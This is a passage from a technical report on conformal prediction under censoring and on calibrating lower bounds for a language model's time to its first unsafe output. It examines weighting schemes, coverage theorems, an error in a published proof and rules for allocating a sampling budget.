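Each prompt's weight estimates 1/P(C ≥ f_a(x) | x). If the quantile model were perfect, a = 0.1 would give 90% coverage. An overly optimistic model requires a lower level, perhaps 0.06. Because prompts leave the usable group as the bounds rise, α̂(a) can go down as well as up. Gui and colleagues therefore choose the highest level for which α̂ stays at or below α at that level and every lower one, and use the predicted quantile at that level as the bound.

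The weights become very large if few prompts like x reach time f_a(x) before censoring. A second version of the method caps each proposed bound so that C reaches it with an estimated probability of at least 1/ln n, where n is the size of the calibration set. For n = 1,000, this limits the weights to at most about 6.9. In simulations where censoring varied strongly with the covariates, the version without this cap gave erratic bounds.

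The coverage theorem is of PAC type. It assumes conditionally independent censoring, independent draws, bounds that change continuously with a, and bounded estimated weights. With probability at least 1 − δ over the data, coverage is at least 1 − α minus the largest value, over all levels a, of

E|ŵ(X)/(w(X)π̂) − 1| + √((1 + γ² + max(1, γ − 1)²) ln(1/δ)/n).

Here w is the true weight, ŵ the estimated weight, π̂ the average of ŵ/w, and γ the cap on ŵ divided by π̂. The first term is the unknown error from inaccurate weights. The second term comes from the finite calibration set. The theorem holds at every sample size, but the second term can be large. With exact weights, a cap of 5, 1,000 calibration prompts and δ = 0.05, it is 35 percentage points, and reducing it to 2 points takes about 315,000 prompts.

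Much of that margin comes from loose inequalities. For the fixed cutoff of 500 in the same example, Pournaderi's margin that allows for rare errors is 7.6 points. The adaptive method also does far better in practice than its theorem guarantees. In one simulation with 2,000 cases, Gui and colleagues found coverage of essentially 90%, with higher bounds than the fixed-cutoff method.

### Double robustness

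Candès and colleagues show that the coverage guarantee is doubly robust, meaning that coverage approaches at least 1 − α if either the censoring probabilities or the relevant quantile of min(T, c₀) is estimated accurately.

The example with short and long prompts shows why wrong weights do no harm when the quantile model is accurate. Suppose the model correctly predicts 56 generations for long prompts and 500 for short ones. Then 10% of each group fails before its predicted time, so any weighted average of the two failure rates is 10%. In this case coverage is also close to 90% for each individual prompt, which accurate weights alone would not achieve.

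Now suppose both models are wrong. The evaluator ignores the weights and predicts the same failure time for every prompt. Among the kept prompts, 10% fail by about generation 192, so the evaluator reports that as the bound. In the full population, 19% of prompts fail by then, so coverage is 81% instead of 90%.

Some errors in the weights do not break coverage, even with a poor predictor. Candès and colleagues consider an evaluator who estimates weights although censoring is completely independent. Coverage still holds if the estimated weights never decrease as the scores increase, because the extra weight then goes to cases where the predictor was too optimistic, which lowers the bounds.

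The theorem also requires that neither the true nor the estimated weights be too extreme on average. The part that relies on the quantile model requires T to have a smooth distribution near the quantile, and the corresponding theorem of Gui and colleagues requires a bounded density and predictions that are accurate for all prompts at once. Because T counts generations, its distribution is not smooth. An evaluator can smooth it by subtracting an independent random number between 0 and 1 from each observed T, which lowers the bound by at most about one generation.

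Double robustness is weaker than a distribution-free finite-sample guarantee. The theorem of Candès and colleagues covers only the limit in which the training and calibration sets both grow indefinitely, and gives no sample size at which coverage must have reached 90% or even 85%. The evaluator also cannot confirm from the data that one of the models is good enough. Under Type I censoring, the evaluator can test the censoring model against the recorded limits, but has no data to test the model of T beyond the longest limit.

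The impossibility result for min(T, C) implies that, at any sample size, a doubly robust bound that exceeds min(T, C) more than 10% of the time under some distribution must cover T less than 90% of the time under another. Any gain over the simple bound therefore depends on one of the two models being right.

### When early failures hide the censoring time

Neither cutoff method works directly under general right-censoring. A prompt that failed at generation 30 may have had a censoring time C of 40 or 4,000, so the evaluator cannot tell whether C reached the cutoff c₀. Keeping only prompts with an observed time of at least c₀ would not solve this, because it would discard every failure before c₀.

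Sesia and Svetnik (2025), in *Doubly Robust Conformalized Survival Analysis with Right-Censored Data*, fill in the missing censoring times with a machine learning model and then apply weighted conformal prediction as if the data had come from Type I censoring. The method is doubly robust only asymptotically.

Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025) take a different approach in *Conformalized Survival Analysis for General Right-Censored Data*, a separate paper from their work on time to first unsafe output. They weight cases by the probability that follow-up lasts long enough. According to Yang and Zhao, this gives a finite-sample PAC-type guarantee, with a loss of coverage that depends on the error in the weights.

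*Conformal predictive intervals in survival analysis* (Qin, Piao and colleagues, 2024) points out a danger in weighting observed failures. Suppose all prompts are alike, half fail at generation 10 and half at generation 100, and censoring stops half of all runs at generation 50. The observed failures then include all of the early ones but only half of the late ones, so two thirds are early, and late failures need twice the weight of early ones. An evaluator who weights them equally will conclude that a correct model of T is too optimistic and will wrongly adjust it. Double robustness fails because the weights depend on T, whereas the weights for a fixed cutoff depend only on the prompt.

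Qin and colleagues build intervals with asymptotically valid coverage by repeatedly resampling the data. They warn that the upper end of an interval can be inaccurate when censoring is heavy, and suggest predicting the smaller of T and the longest observed failure time instead.

Farina and colleagues (2025) restore double robustness by combining inverse-censoring weights with predictions for the censored cases. Mao (2026) explains in *Conformal prediction for censored life history data* that these predictions use each patient's characteristics and how long the patient has gone without the event. The coverage estimate is consistent if either the censoring model or the survival model is correct.

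Si and Qiu use a closely related estimate. For each calibration case, they start with the model's predicted probability that T exceeds the proposed bound. They lower it if the event came before the bound, and raise it a little for each stretch of follow-up without the event. They divide these adjustments by the probability of remaining uncensored to account for cases that were censored early. The average of the adjusted values over the calibration set is the estimated coverage, ψ̂.

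To allow for chance, they subtract a margin of zσ̂/√n from ψ̂, where σ̂ is the standard deviation of the adjusted values and z is 1.645 for 95% confidence. They then choose the highest quantile level such that the result is at least 1 − α at that level and every lower one. With no censoring, σ is 0.3 at 90% coverage, so the margin is 1.6 percentage points for 1,000 calibration cases. Censoring increases σ and therefore the margin.

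That margin is much smaller than 35 points because it relies on a normal approximation, which becomes exact only as n grows. It also requires both models to be accurate enough that, roughly, the product of their errors shrinks faster than 1/√n, as it does if each error shrinks a little faster than n^(−1/4). If only one model is accurate, a modified version still has asymptotically valid marginal coverage, but the 95% confidence statement no longer follows.

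"Asymptotic PAC" has two meanings in this literature. For Si and Qiu's method, the probability that true coverage is at least 90% approaches 95% or more as the calibration set grows. For Farina and colleagues' method, there is at least a 95% probability that true coverage is no lower than 90% minus a gap that shrinks to zero. A method could meet the second definition even if its true coverage were slightly below 90% on every calibration set, however large. Si and Qiu suggest that their version may be preferable where safety matters.

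| Method | Censoring times | Guarantee | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candès and colleagues, known weights | Known | Marginal, finite-sample | True censoring probabilities |
| Candès and colleagues, estimated weights | Known | Marginal, asymptotic | Either model accurate |
| Gui and colleagues | Known | PAC with a stated loss, finite-sample | Bounded weights; either model accurate for a small loss |
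| Davidov and colleagues, survival method | Hidden | PAC with a stated loss, finite-sample | Accurate weights for a small loss |
| Sesia and Svetnik | Hidden | Asymptotic | Either model accurate |
| Farina and colleagues | Hidden | PAC, with a coverage gap that vanishes | Either model accurate |
| Si and Qiu | Hidden | PAC, with a confidence gap that vanishes | Both models accurate |

In *Conformalized Survival Counterfactuals Prediction for General Right-Censored Data*, Ren, Yan and colleagues (2026) predict survival under each of several treatments and claim an exact guarantee rather than a PAC one. They assume strong ignorability, which includes the condition that, given the recorded covariates, the choice of treatment carries no information about how the patient would do under any of the treatments. They then reduce the problem to weighted conformal prediction, where exact coverage generally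 requires the true weights.

### Estimating the censoring weights

With Type I data, estimating P(C ≥ c₀ | X) is an ordinary prediction problem, because the evaluator has a value of C for every prompt. When censoring times are hidden, the standard method is the Kaplan–Meier estimator with T and C swapped. At each generation, it computes the fraction of runs still under observation that are censored there, subtracts that fraction from one to get the probability of continuing, and multiplies these probabilities together.

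When time is a count of generations, the failure time T and the censoring time C can be equal. A prompt that fails on the last generation before its limit has T = C and counts as a failure. Yang and Zhao note that the estimator must therefore remove failures from the group under observation before counting the runs censored at that time. They also set a minimum of 0.05 for the estimated probabilities in their experiments, so no weight can exceed 20.

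Even correct weights can give a wrong estimate if the evaluator combines them badly. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Weighting Scheme and Construction in IPCW Survival Estimation*, compare several formulas for the probability that T is at least t. Suppose every prompt has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing on each generation, and every run is limited to 100 generations. No run stops early except by failing, so each observed failure has the correct weight of 1. The true probability of reaching generation 50 safely is 95.2%. Subtracting the share of prompts that fail before then from 1 gives this answer. Using the share of prompts observed to fail at generation 50 or later gives 4.7%, because most prompts would fail only after the limit and so aren't counted. Dividing the number of failures observed at generation 50 or later by the total number of observed failures gives 50%.

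Chen and colleagues show that the two faulty formulas require a positive chance of observing every possible failure time, however late. An evaluation that caps the number of generations can't meet that condition. The first formula requires a positive chance only for failure times up to generation 50.

### Coverage under heavy censoring

Yang and Zhao measured how much the weights matter when there are several kinds of event (competing risks). They predict which kind of event, if any, will come first within a fixed horizon. For a language model, the labels might be toxic text, leaked personal data or no unsafe output within 100 generations. Each prediction is a set of labels that should contain the right one 90% of the time.

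The evaluator knows a run's label if the run lasts until its first event or the end of the horizon. A clean run must last the whole horizon to get a label, so clean runs are the most likely to lack one. In simulations, Yang and Zhao compared unweighted calibration on the labelled cases with a version that weights each case by the inverse of its probability of getting a label. The predictor used the true probabilities of each label, and censoring did not depend on the covariates.

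| Censoring rate | Share with no event by the horizon | Unweighted coverage | Weighted coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 54% | 90.6% | 90.1% |
| 50% | 54% | 91.9% | 90.3% |
| 75% | 54% | 93.7% | 90.5% |
| 50% | 22% | 87.7% | 91.0% |

At 75% censoring, the weighted method was still within one percentage point of its target, although the standard error of its measured coverage was more than twice as large as at 20% censoring. The unweighted method's coverage was too high in some designs and too low in others. When clean runs are common, the predictor tends to give them a high probability, so they have low scores, and losing many of them makes the predictor look worse than it is and the sets too large. When clean runs are rare, they have high scores, and losing them makes the sets too small. Each row averages only 20 simulated datasets, but a rerun of the last design with 200 datasets gave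 87.2% for the unweighted method.

These results contradict a recommendation by Dang and colleagues (2026) to switch methods once censoring exceeds 40%. Yang and Zhao found that the censoring rate at which unweighted calibration becomes unsafe depends on the share of clean runs and on errors in the predictor.

Weighting does not protect coverage if the censoring model is wrong. In a design with two regions that had different censoring patterns, weights from a single Kaplan–Meier curve gave 82.9% coverage, while weights from a separate curve for each region gave 95.0%. An evaluator whose runs crash more often on long prompts would need to estimate the weights separately by prompt length.

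Weighted conformal prediction needs a weight for the new case. When the prediction is a label, that weight depends on when the case will have its event, which is not yet known. A time bound for Type I data does not have this problem. Yang and Zhao use the largest weight the case could have, which is one divided by the estimated probability of staying uncensored for the whole horizon. This keeps coverage at least 1 − α minus the loss from inaccurate weights, but makes the prediction sets somewhat larger.

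### Using what has happened so far

All the bounds on T above use only what the evaluator knows before sampling starts, which may be very little. In *History-Aware Conformal Prediction Sets for Censored Time-to-Event Outcomes*, Wang, Levis and colleagues (2026) calculated the best possible 90% bounds for two simulation designs from earlier papers, using only the initial covariates. The bounds were close to zero even though they used the true quantiles, so better calibration could not have improved them.

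Their method makes a prediction at a chosen time τ for the cases that have not yet had the event, using everything recorded up to that point. Coverage is averaged over these cases. An evaluator could use the method to predict how much longer a prompt will keep producing safe answers after the first 200, given how close those answers came to being unsafe. In the simulations, it shortened the median prediction interval by up to 75% compared with methods that use only initial covariates. On two public medical datasets, the reduction for predictions at year 5 was 9% to 60%.

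The method also allows a weaker assumption about censoring, that the chance of stopping at any moment may depend on the recorded history but, given that history, not on the future. Wang and colleagues' assumption therefore lets an evaluator extend a run because its early answers looked borderline, if the evaluator records how borderline each answer was and includes that in the censoring model.

The guarantee is asymptotic and sensitive to errors in the censoring model. The theorem allows coverage to fall short of its target by up to ‖Ĝ − G‖/(sη²), plus a term that shrinks as 1/√n and contains an unspecified constant. ‖Ĝ − G‖ is the typical error in the estimated probability of staying uncensored, s is the share of cases that survive to τ, and η is the smallest probability of observing an event. If s = 0.5 and η = 0.2, an error of 0.01 allows a loss of 50 percentage points. Two doubly robust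 extensions reduce the dependence on the censoring model.

A more basic obstacle for language models is that η must be above zero for every possible failure time. With a hard limit on generations, the evaluator can never observe later failures, so the method would have to predict the smaller of T and some horizon within the limit.

Mao builds such a horizon into the problem and predicts summaries of everything that happens before it, such as the number of days a patient spends alive and out of hospital in a year. The equivalent for a language model would be the number of unsafe outputs in 100 generations, which requires sampling past the first failure. Calibration then requires knowing whether this number falls in a proposed range, which is often clear before the last generation. If the range is 0 to 3, a fourth unsafe output shows that the number is outside it. If the first 99 generations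 contain two unsafe outputs, the number must be inside the range, because at most one more can follow.

Mao's coverage determining time is the moment when it becomes certain whether a proposed range contains the true outcome. He weights each settled case by the inverse of its probability of remaining uncensored until then. In one of his examples, a patient spends 270 days at home and dies on day 330. By day 170, a proposed range of 140 to 340 days at home is already certain to contain the final total. For a fixed range and known censoring probabilities, Mao proves that using these earlier times never increases the variance of the weighted coverage estimate. For unsettled cases, he adds predicted probabilities of coverage based on the history so far.

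The final method has a finite-sample lower bound on coverage and is asymptotically valid if either the censoring model or the model of the history is correct. However, Mao assumes that censoring is independent of the whole history given the initial covariates. An evaluator who extends borderline runs would violate that assumption, even if they fully recorded why each run continued.

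## Calibration when the evaluator sets the censoring

In medical data, analysts usually have to estimate how likely each patient was to stay under observation. An evaluator who samples from a language model sets each prompt's generation limit, and so can calculate the corresponding probability for each prompt exactly. Davidov and colleagues (AISTATS 2026) use this to put a lower predictive bound on T, which they call the time-to-unsafe-sampling. Their guarantee requires neither an estimated censoring model nor an accurate model of T.

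### Estimating miscoverage with known weights

The method simplifies the adaptive cutoffs of Gui and colleagues, in which each prompt's cutoff is the bound under consideration for it. The evaluator first trains a model to predict quantiles of T, using separate prompts with their own sampling budget. Let q̂_τ(x) be the number of generations before which, according to the model, prompt x will fail with probability τ. For example, a model that predicts a constant unsafe probability p̂(x) per generation gives

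q̂_τ(x) = ln(1 − τ) / ln(1 − p̂(x)).

With p̂(x) = 0.0005 and τ = 0.1, this is 211 generations.

The evaluator chooses a limit Cᵢ for each of n calibration prompts before sampling from it, usually with some randomness. The inverse-censoring weight w_τ(Xᵢ) is one divided by the probability that this limit is at least q̂_τ(Xᵢ). The estimated miscoverage, meaning the share of prompts that fail before their proposed bound, is

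α̂(τ) = (1/n) × Σ w_τ(Xᵢ) × 1{Tᵢ < q̂_τ(Xᵢ) ≤ Cᵢ}.

The indicator 1{…} is 1 if the prompt failed before the proposed bound and had a limit at least as high as that bound, and 0 otherwise. As before, the evaluator picks the highest level τ̂ such that α̂ is at most α at τ̂ and at every lower level, and uses q̂_τ̂(x) as the bound for a new prompt x. Computing that bound takes one call to the trained model and no new generations.

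Suppose 500 of 1,000 calibration prompts are risky, with p̂ = 0.005, and 500 are safer, with p̂ = 0.0005. The evaluator wants to check levels up to 0.2, which takes 45 generations for a risky prompt and 447 for a safer one. To save compute, the evaluator gives every risky prompt a limit of 45, gives each safer prompt a limit of 447 with probability 1/4, and skips the other safer prompts. Risky prompts then have weight 1 and safer ones have weight 4.

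| Level τ | Proposed bounds (risky, safer) | Observed failures (risky, safer) | α̂(τ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10, 103 | 40, 9 | (40 + 4 × 9)/1,000 = 7.6% |
| 0.07 | 14, 145 | 55, 11 | (55 + 4 × 11)/1,000 = 9.9% |
| 0.10 | 21, 211 | 77, 16 | (77 + 4 × 16)/1,000 = 14.1% |

If α̂ first exceeds 10% just above τ = 0.07, the model's predictions were too optimistic. The evaluator then uses τ = 0.07, and a new, safer prompt gets a bound of about 145 generations instead of 211.

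Gui and colleagues divide by the total weight of the usable prompts instead of by n, because their estimated weights may all be wrong by a common factor. True weights don't have this problem. In the example, chance might give 140 of the safer prompts a long limit instead of the expected 125. The total weight would then be 1,060, but Davidov and colleagues would still divide by 1,000.

### Why the estimate is unbiased

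Let Vᵢ be the term that prompt i contributes to the sum, and let m(x) be the probability that T < q̂_τ(x) for prompt x. Because C and T are independent given the prompt, the probability that the limit is long enough and the prompt fails early is the product of the two separate probabilities. Therefore

E[Vᵢ | Xᵢ] = w_τ(Xᵢ) × P(Cᵢ ≥ q̂_τ(Xᵢ) | Xᵢ) × m(Xᵢ) = m(Xᵢ).

The first two factors cancel by the definition of the weight. Averaging over prompts then gives P(T < q̂_τ(X)), the true miscoverage at level τ. This result holds for any number of prompts and any quantile model, however inaccurate.

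The same calculation gives the variance. Vᵢ is either 0 or the weight wᵢ, so the mean of Vᵢ² is wᵢ × m(Xᵢ), and given the prompts,

Var(α̂) = (1/n²) × Σ (wᵢ m(Xᵢ) − m(Xᵢ)²).

If every prompt has the same m, this equals (m w̄ − m²)/n, where w̄ is the average weight. In the example, w̄ is 2.5, so the standard error at 10% miscoverage is about 1.5 percentage points. It would be 0.9 points if the evaluator had followed every prompt to its full limit.

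The estimate α̂ is unbiased at a level chosen in advance, but the evaluator chooses τ̂ after seeing the estimates, which favours levels where α̂ happens to be too low. The coverage theorem has to account for this selection.

### The coverage theorem

Davidov and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ over the calibration data, a new prompt satisfies T ≥ L(X) with probability at least

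1 − α − √((2γ² + 5) × ln(1/δ)/n),

where γ is the weight cap. If the cap varies with the level τ, the formula uses the largest one. The guarantee is of PAC type and holds at every sample size, for any language model and any sampling budget, under the following assumptions.

| Assumption | Example of a violation |
|---|---|
| Calibration and new prompts are independent draws from one distribution | Red-team prompts in calibration, ordinary users' prompts in deployment |
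| Given the prompt, the limit C is independent of T | Raising a limit after a borderline answer |
| Given all the prompts, the pairs (C, T) for different prompts are independent | An attacker who applies lessons from one prompt to the next |
| The evaluator uses the true weights, and none exceeds γ | Runs that crash at an unknown rate |
| q̂_τ(x) never decreases as τ rises, and changes continuously | A model whose predicted 10% quantile is above its 20% quantile |

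The evaluator can fix the last violation by sorting the predicted quantiles for each prompt. Setting q̂₀(x) to zero guarantees that at least one level passes the test.

These assumptions allow any dependence between successive generations from the same prompt, because each prompt contributes a single term Vᵢ and the calculation above used only the distribution of T given the prompt. Generations can share a conversation history, or an attacker can rewrite a jailbreak after each refusal, as long as new prompts face the same procedure. However, the attacker must not adapt to the limit. If an attacker knows that 500 attempts are available and saves the best ideas for the end, T depends on C, which violates the second assumption.

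The price of this generality is that n counts prompts, not generations. Five hundred generations from one prompt count as one observation of T.

In the simulations of Davidov and colleagues, n was 45,000 and γ was 10. With δ = 0.05, the subtracted term is

√(205 × 2.996/45,000) = 0.117.

For a target of 90%, the theorem guarantees only 78.3% coverage, although the measured coverage was close to 90%. The experiment with real prompts used γ = 2 and about 19,888 calibration prompts, which lowers the guarantee by 4.4 points from the target, to 85.6%.

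Knowing the weights does not improve the constant. With exact weights, the theorem of Gui and colleagues gives 11.0 points in the first case and 3.0 in the second. Both theorems are looser than necessary.

### Why one level is enough

The evaluator may check up to 2n + 1 levels, but the selection rule makes a union bound over them unnecessary. A union bound, the usual way to allow for many checks, divides δ among the levels. For 90,001 levels fixed in advance, this would raise ln(1/δ) from 3.0 to 14.4 and more than double the subtracted term.

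Let Δ be the subtracted term and τ* the highest level whose true miscoverage is at most α + Δ. The level τ* depends on the trained model and the distribution of prompts and outputs, but not on the calibration data. True miscoverage never falls as τ rises, because a higher level never lowers any prompt's bound. So coverage can be too low only if τ̂ is above τ*.

Take a level λ slightly above τ*. If τ̂ is above λ, then α̂(λ) is at most α, because the rule requires this at every level below τ̂. But the true miscoverage at λ is more than α + Δ. The probability of a bad calibration set is therefore no more than the probability that one average at one level fixed in advance is too low by at least Δ. Letting λ approach τ* completes the argument.

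A rule that chose the highest level with α̂ ≤ α, even if α̂ exceeded α at a lower level, would lose this protection. Since α̂ can fall as τ rises, a dangerously high level could pass by chance. The two rules agree in the example with risky and safer prompts, because every sampled prompt stays usable at all levels up to 0.2, so α̂ cannot fall.

### A missing square root in the printed proof

It remains to bound the probability that α̂(λ) ≤ α. The proof starts from Markov's inequality, which gives, for any t > 0,

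P(α̂(λ) ≤ α) ≤ E[exp(t(α − α̂(λ)))].

Davidov and colleagues then deal with the random limits, outputs and prompts in turn. The limits contribute a factor of at most exp(γ²t²/(8n)), and the outputs contribute exp(t²/(8n)). The remaining factor, from the prompts, is E[exp(tD)], where D is α minus the average of m(Xᵢ) over the calibration prompts.

Equation (26) of the proof bounds this by the square root of E[exp(2tD)], which is correct. By equation (28), the square root has disappeared, and the proof continues with

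E[exp(2tD)] ≤ exp(t²/(2n) − 2tΔ).

Leaving out the square root can make the probability of failure look smaller than it is, because the square root of a number below 1 is larger than the number itself. With the square root restored, the bound is exp(t²/(4n) − tΔ). The omission doubles −tΔ, the term that makes the probability small. Equation (29) also counts the factor from the limits twice, but this error is harmless because it only loosens the result.

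The theorem is nevertheless true as stated. The last step of the printed proof uses a value of t far from the best one, and so gives up a factor of eight in the exponent. With the square root restored and the double counting removed, the probability of failure is at most

exp((γ² + 3)t²/(8n) − tΔ).

Choosing t = 4nΔ/(γ² + 3) makes this exp(−2nΔ²/(γ² + 3)), which equals δ when Δ = √((γ² + 3) × ln(1/δ)/(2n)). This Δ is always smaller than the printed term. For γ = 10 and n = 45,000, it is 5.9 points. Using the best value of t in the printed proof without restoring the square root would have given 4.1 points, which the argument does not support.

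The square root comes from the proof by Gui and colleagues. They use the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality to separate the error in estimated weights from the rest, and they keep the square root throughout. True weights have no such error, so the step is unnecessary when they are used.

### Two tighter bounds

The two derivations in this subsection are this report's, not the paper's. The first uses Hoeffding's lemma: if a random variable Z has mean zero and takes values in an interval of width r, then E[exp(sZ)] ≤ exp(s²r²/8).

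Given all the calibration prompts, the terms Vᵢ are independent, lie between 0 and γ, and have means m(Xᵢ). Applying the lemma to each term with s = t/n in absolute value gives a combined factor of exp(γ²t²/(8n)). The values m(Xᵢ) are themselves independent, lie between 0 and 1, and have a mean of at least α + Δ. Applying the lemma again gives a factor of exp(t²/(8n)). Together,

P(α̂(λ) ≤ α) ≤ exp((γ² + 1)t²/(8n) − tΔ).

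The best choice is t = 4nΔ/(γ² + 1), which gives exp(−2nΔ²/(γ² + 1)). Setting this equal to δ yields

Δ = √((γ² + 1) × ln(1/δ)/(2n)).

For γ = 10 and n = 45,000, Δ is 5.8 points, half the printed value.

The argument treats prompts and outputs separately because, under a shared sampling budget, each prompt's weight can depend on all the other prompts. If each weight depends only on its own prompt, the terms Vᵢ are fully independent and applying the lemma once is enough. The "+ 1" then disappears, leaving the simplest of Pournaderi's margins for importance weights.

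Hoeffding's lemma uses only the range of Vᵢ, from 0 to γ. But Vᵢ is usually 0, because most prompts do not fail before their bound. Its mean square is wᵢ × m(Xᵢ), which is at most γ × m(Xᵢ). With γ = 10 and m = 0.1, the mean square is at most 1, whereas a variable ranging from 0 to 10 could have one as high as 100.

To use this, start from the inequality e^(−x) ≤ 1 − x + x²/2, which holds for every x ≥ 0. Since 1 + y ≤ e^y for any y, it follows that, given the prompts and for any s ≥ 0,

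E[exp(−sVᵢ)] ≤ exp(−m(Xᵢ) × u), where u = s − γs²/2.

Let m̄ be the true miscoverage at level λ. Because m(Xᵢ) lies between 0 and 1, its mean square is at most m̄. Provided u is not negative, the same inequality gives

E[exp(−u × m(Xᵢ))] ≤ exp(−m̄(u − u²/2)) ≤ exp(−m̄(s − (γ + 1)s²/2)),

where the last step uses u ≤ s. Multiplying over n prompts, including the factor exp(nsα) from Markov's inequality, and using m̄ ≥ α + Δ gives

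P(α̂(λ) ≤ α) ≤ exp(−n[sΔ − (γ + 1)(α + Δ)s²/2]).

The best value of s is Δ/((γ + 1)(α + Δ)). It is below 1/(γ + 1), so u is positive as required. The probability is then at most exp(−nΔ²/(2(γ + 1)(α + Δ))). Setting this equal to δ yields

Δ² = 2(γ + 1)(α + Δ) × ln(1/δ)/n.

This is a quadratic equation in Δ, and its positive solution is Δ = (b + √(b² + 4bα))/2, where b = 2(γ + 1) × ln(1/δ)/n. For γ = 10 and n = 45,000, b is 0.00146 and Δ is 1.3 points.

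| Bound at α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 | γ = 10, n = 45,000 | γ = 2, n = 19,888 |
|---|---|---|
| Printed theorem | 11.7 points (78.3% guaranteed) | 4.4 points (85.6%) |
| Hoeffding's lemma | 5.8 points (84.2%) | 1.9 points (88.1%) |
| Mean-square version | 1.3 points (88.7%) | 1.0 point (89.0%) |

Further gains at this level of coverage would be small. If every weight were 10, the standard error of α̂ at 10% miscoverage would be 0.47 percentage points, and a normal approximation would give a one-sided 95% margin of about 0.8 points.

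An evaluator who needs guaranteed coverage of 90% can run the calibration with an α smaller than 10%. In the first case, the mean-square version requires α = 8.8%, and the version based on Hoeffding's lemma requires 4.2%. With the printed theorem, no α works, because the subtracted term alone is more than 10 percentage points.

### When the tolerated miscoverage is very small

An additive error of 1.3 percentage points matters little when α is 10%, but when α is 0.1%, the true miscoverage could be fourteen times the target. Safety evaluators may need an α this small, because a time bound at coverage 1 − α limits the population rate p̄ only to about α.

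At α = 0.001, with γ = 10, n = 45,000 and δ = 0.05 as before, the printed theorem guarantees only that miscoverage is at most 11.8%, or 118 times the target. Lowering α further hardly changes the 11.8% bound. In the mean-square version, Δ shrinks along with α, to 0.21 percentage points, so miscoverage is at most 0.31%, about three times the target.

For Δ to be at most α = 0.001, the printed theorem requires about 614 million calibration prompts, the version based on Hoeffding's lemma requires about 151 million, and the mean-square version requires 4(γ + 1) × ln(1/δ)/α, or about 132,000. Making α ten times smaller multiplies the first two numbers by 100 and the third by 10.

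Even the best analysis is limited by how few failures are observed. Suppose every prompt has a one-in-ten chance of a long enough limit, so every weight is 10. Each observed failure then adds 10/45,000, or 0.022 percentage points, to α̂, and a level passes the test at α = 0.001 only with four or fewer observed failures. That few would still occur about 5% of the time if true miscoverage were 0.2%, so an exact calculation cannot guarantee miscoverage below about twice the target.

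With no failures, the evaluator would have about 4,500 clean runs, and the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.067% on miscoverage. Getting below that would require more prompts or a higher chance of following each one to its bound.

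## Dividing a sampling budget among prompts

If an evaluator followed every calibration prompt to its proposed bound, every weight would be 1, but few evaluators can run that many generations. Let B be the number of generations planned for n calibration prompts, an average of B/n per prompt. Davidov and colleagues compare several rules for dividing B. Each rule sets the sampling limits from the prompts alone, before sampling starts, so the coverage theorem applies to all of them. Rules that move budget between prompts in response to early outputs need different proofs. The rules they compare differ in the size of their weights, and therefore in the variance of the estimated miscoverage α̂.

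### Independent geometric limits

The baseline rule, which Davidov and colleagues call Naive, draws every limit from the same geometric distribution with mean B/n, regardless of the prompt. If the mean is 100 generations, a limit is at least q with probability 0.99^(q−1). This probability is 12% for a proposed bound of 211, 1.1% for 447, and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000. The corresponding weights are 8, 88 and 23,000.

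Most of the budget is wasted. A run with a limit of 300 provides no information about a bound of 447, and a run with a limit of 900 may continue long after generation 447. Of the 100 generations planned for the average prompt, only about 5 (447 × 1.1%) contribute to the estimate at that bound.

By Markov's inequality, no distribution of limits with mean 100 can reach 447 with probability above 100/447, or 22%. The evaluator achieves this maximum by giving the prompt a limit of 447 with probability 22% and otherwise skipping it. This reduces the weight from 88 to 4.5 while keeping the mean limit at 100.

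### Full follow-up or none

The other rules all sample this way, so the evaluator must decide in advance how long a full run can be. Davidov and colleagues choose a quantile level, τ_prior, that they expect to exceed the calibrated level τ̂, and a ceiling M on the length of any run. The budget for a full run on prompt i is then fᵢ, the smaller of M and the prompt's predicted τ_prior-quantile. The evaluator samples the prompt up to fᵢ with probability πᵢ and otherwise does not sample it. Its weight is 1/πᵢ at every level up to τ_prior, because a run long enough for the highest level is long enough for all the lower ones.

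A poor choice of τ_prior can make the bounds less informative but cannot invalidate them. If τ_prior is too low, the evaluator cannot fully correct a predictor that is too cautious. Under the geometric model, τ_prior = 0.2 lets calibration raise a 10% quantile by a factor of at most 2.1. Davidov and colleagues suggest 0.2 as a reasonable value for 90% coverage, but their experiments use 10^(−1/4), or about 0.56, which allows a factor of 7.8. The higher value also makes untrimmed runs 3.7 times as long as they are at 0.2.

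### The square-root rule

When every prompt has the same miscoverage, the variance of α̂ increases linearly with the average weight. The Optimised rule therefore solves

minimise (1/n) × Σ 1/πᵢ, subject to Σ fᵢπᵢ ≤ B and 0 < πᵢ ≤ 1.

If the costs add up to no more than B, every πᵢ is 1. Otherwise the solution uses the whole budget, since raising any probability lowers the average weight. The objective is convex and the constraint is linear, so the evaluator can find the minimum by differentiating the Lagrangian,

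(1/n) × Σ 1/πᵢ + λ(Σ fᵢπᵢ − B).

Setting the derivative with respect to πᵢ to zero gives 1/(nπᵢ²) = λfᵢ. Writing k for 1/√(nλ) and limiting each probability to 1,

πᵢ = min(1, k/√fᵢ).

The planned total rises with k, so bisection finds the value of k at which it equals B. If following up one prompt takes four times as many generations as following up another, and neither is certain to be followed up, the first gets half the follow-up probability of the second and twice the planned generations.

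Suppose three prompts need 100, 400 and 1,600 generations, and the budget is 700. With k = 10, the probabilities are 1, 0.5 and 0.25, and the planned total is 100 + 200 + 400 = 700 generations. A simpler rule, πᵢ = min(B/(n × fᵢ), 1), allots each prompt up to an equal share of the budget, about 233 generations. Davidov and colleagues call this rule Basic when it has no ceiling M and Trimmed when it does.

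| Rule | Probability of full follow-up | Weights | Average weight | Planned generations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric limits | 0.65, 0.18, 0.001 | 1.5, 5.5, 961 | 323 | 700 |
| Equal shares | 1, 0.58, 0.15 | 1, 1.7, 6.9 | 3.19 | 567 |
| Optimised | 1, 0.5, 0.25 | 1, 2, 4 | 2.33 | 700 |

The prompt that needs the fewest generations cannot use its full share, so the equal-shares rule leaves 133 generations unused. Most of the Optimised rule's advantage here comes from using them. Dividing them equally between the two prompts that need the most generations would alone lower the average weight to 2.56.

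When the budget is too small to follow any prompt with certainty, both rules use the whole budget. The average weight under the Optimised rule is then (average of √f)²/(average of f) times the average weight under equal shares. If f is 400 for half the prompts and 1,600 for the other half, the Optimised rule reduces the average weight by 10%. If the values are 100 and 10,000, it reduces it by 40%. If the ceiling M lowers f to the same value for every prompt, the two rules are identical.

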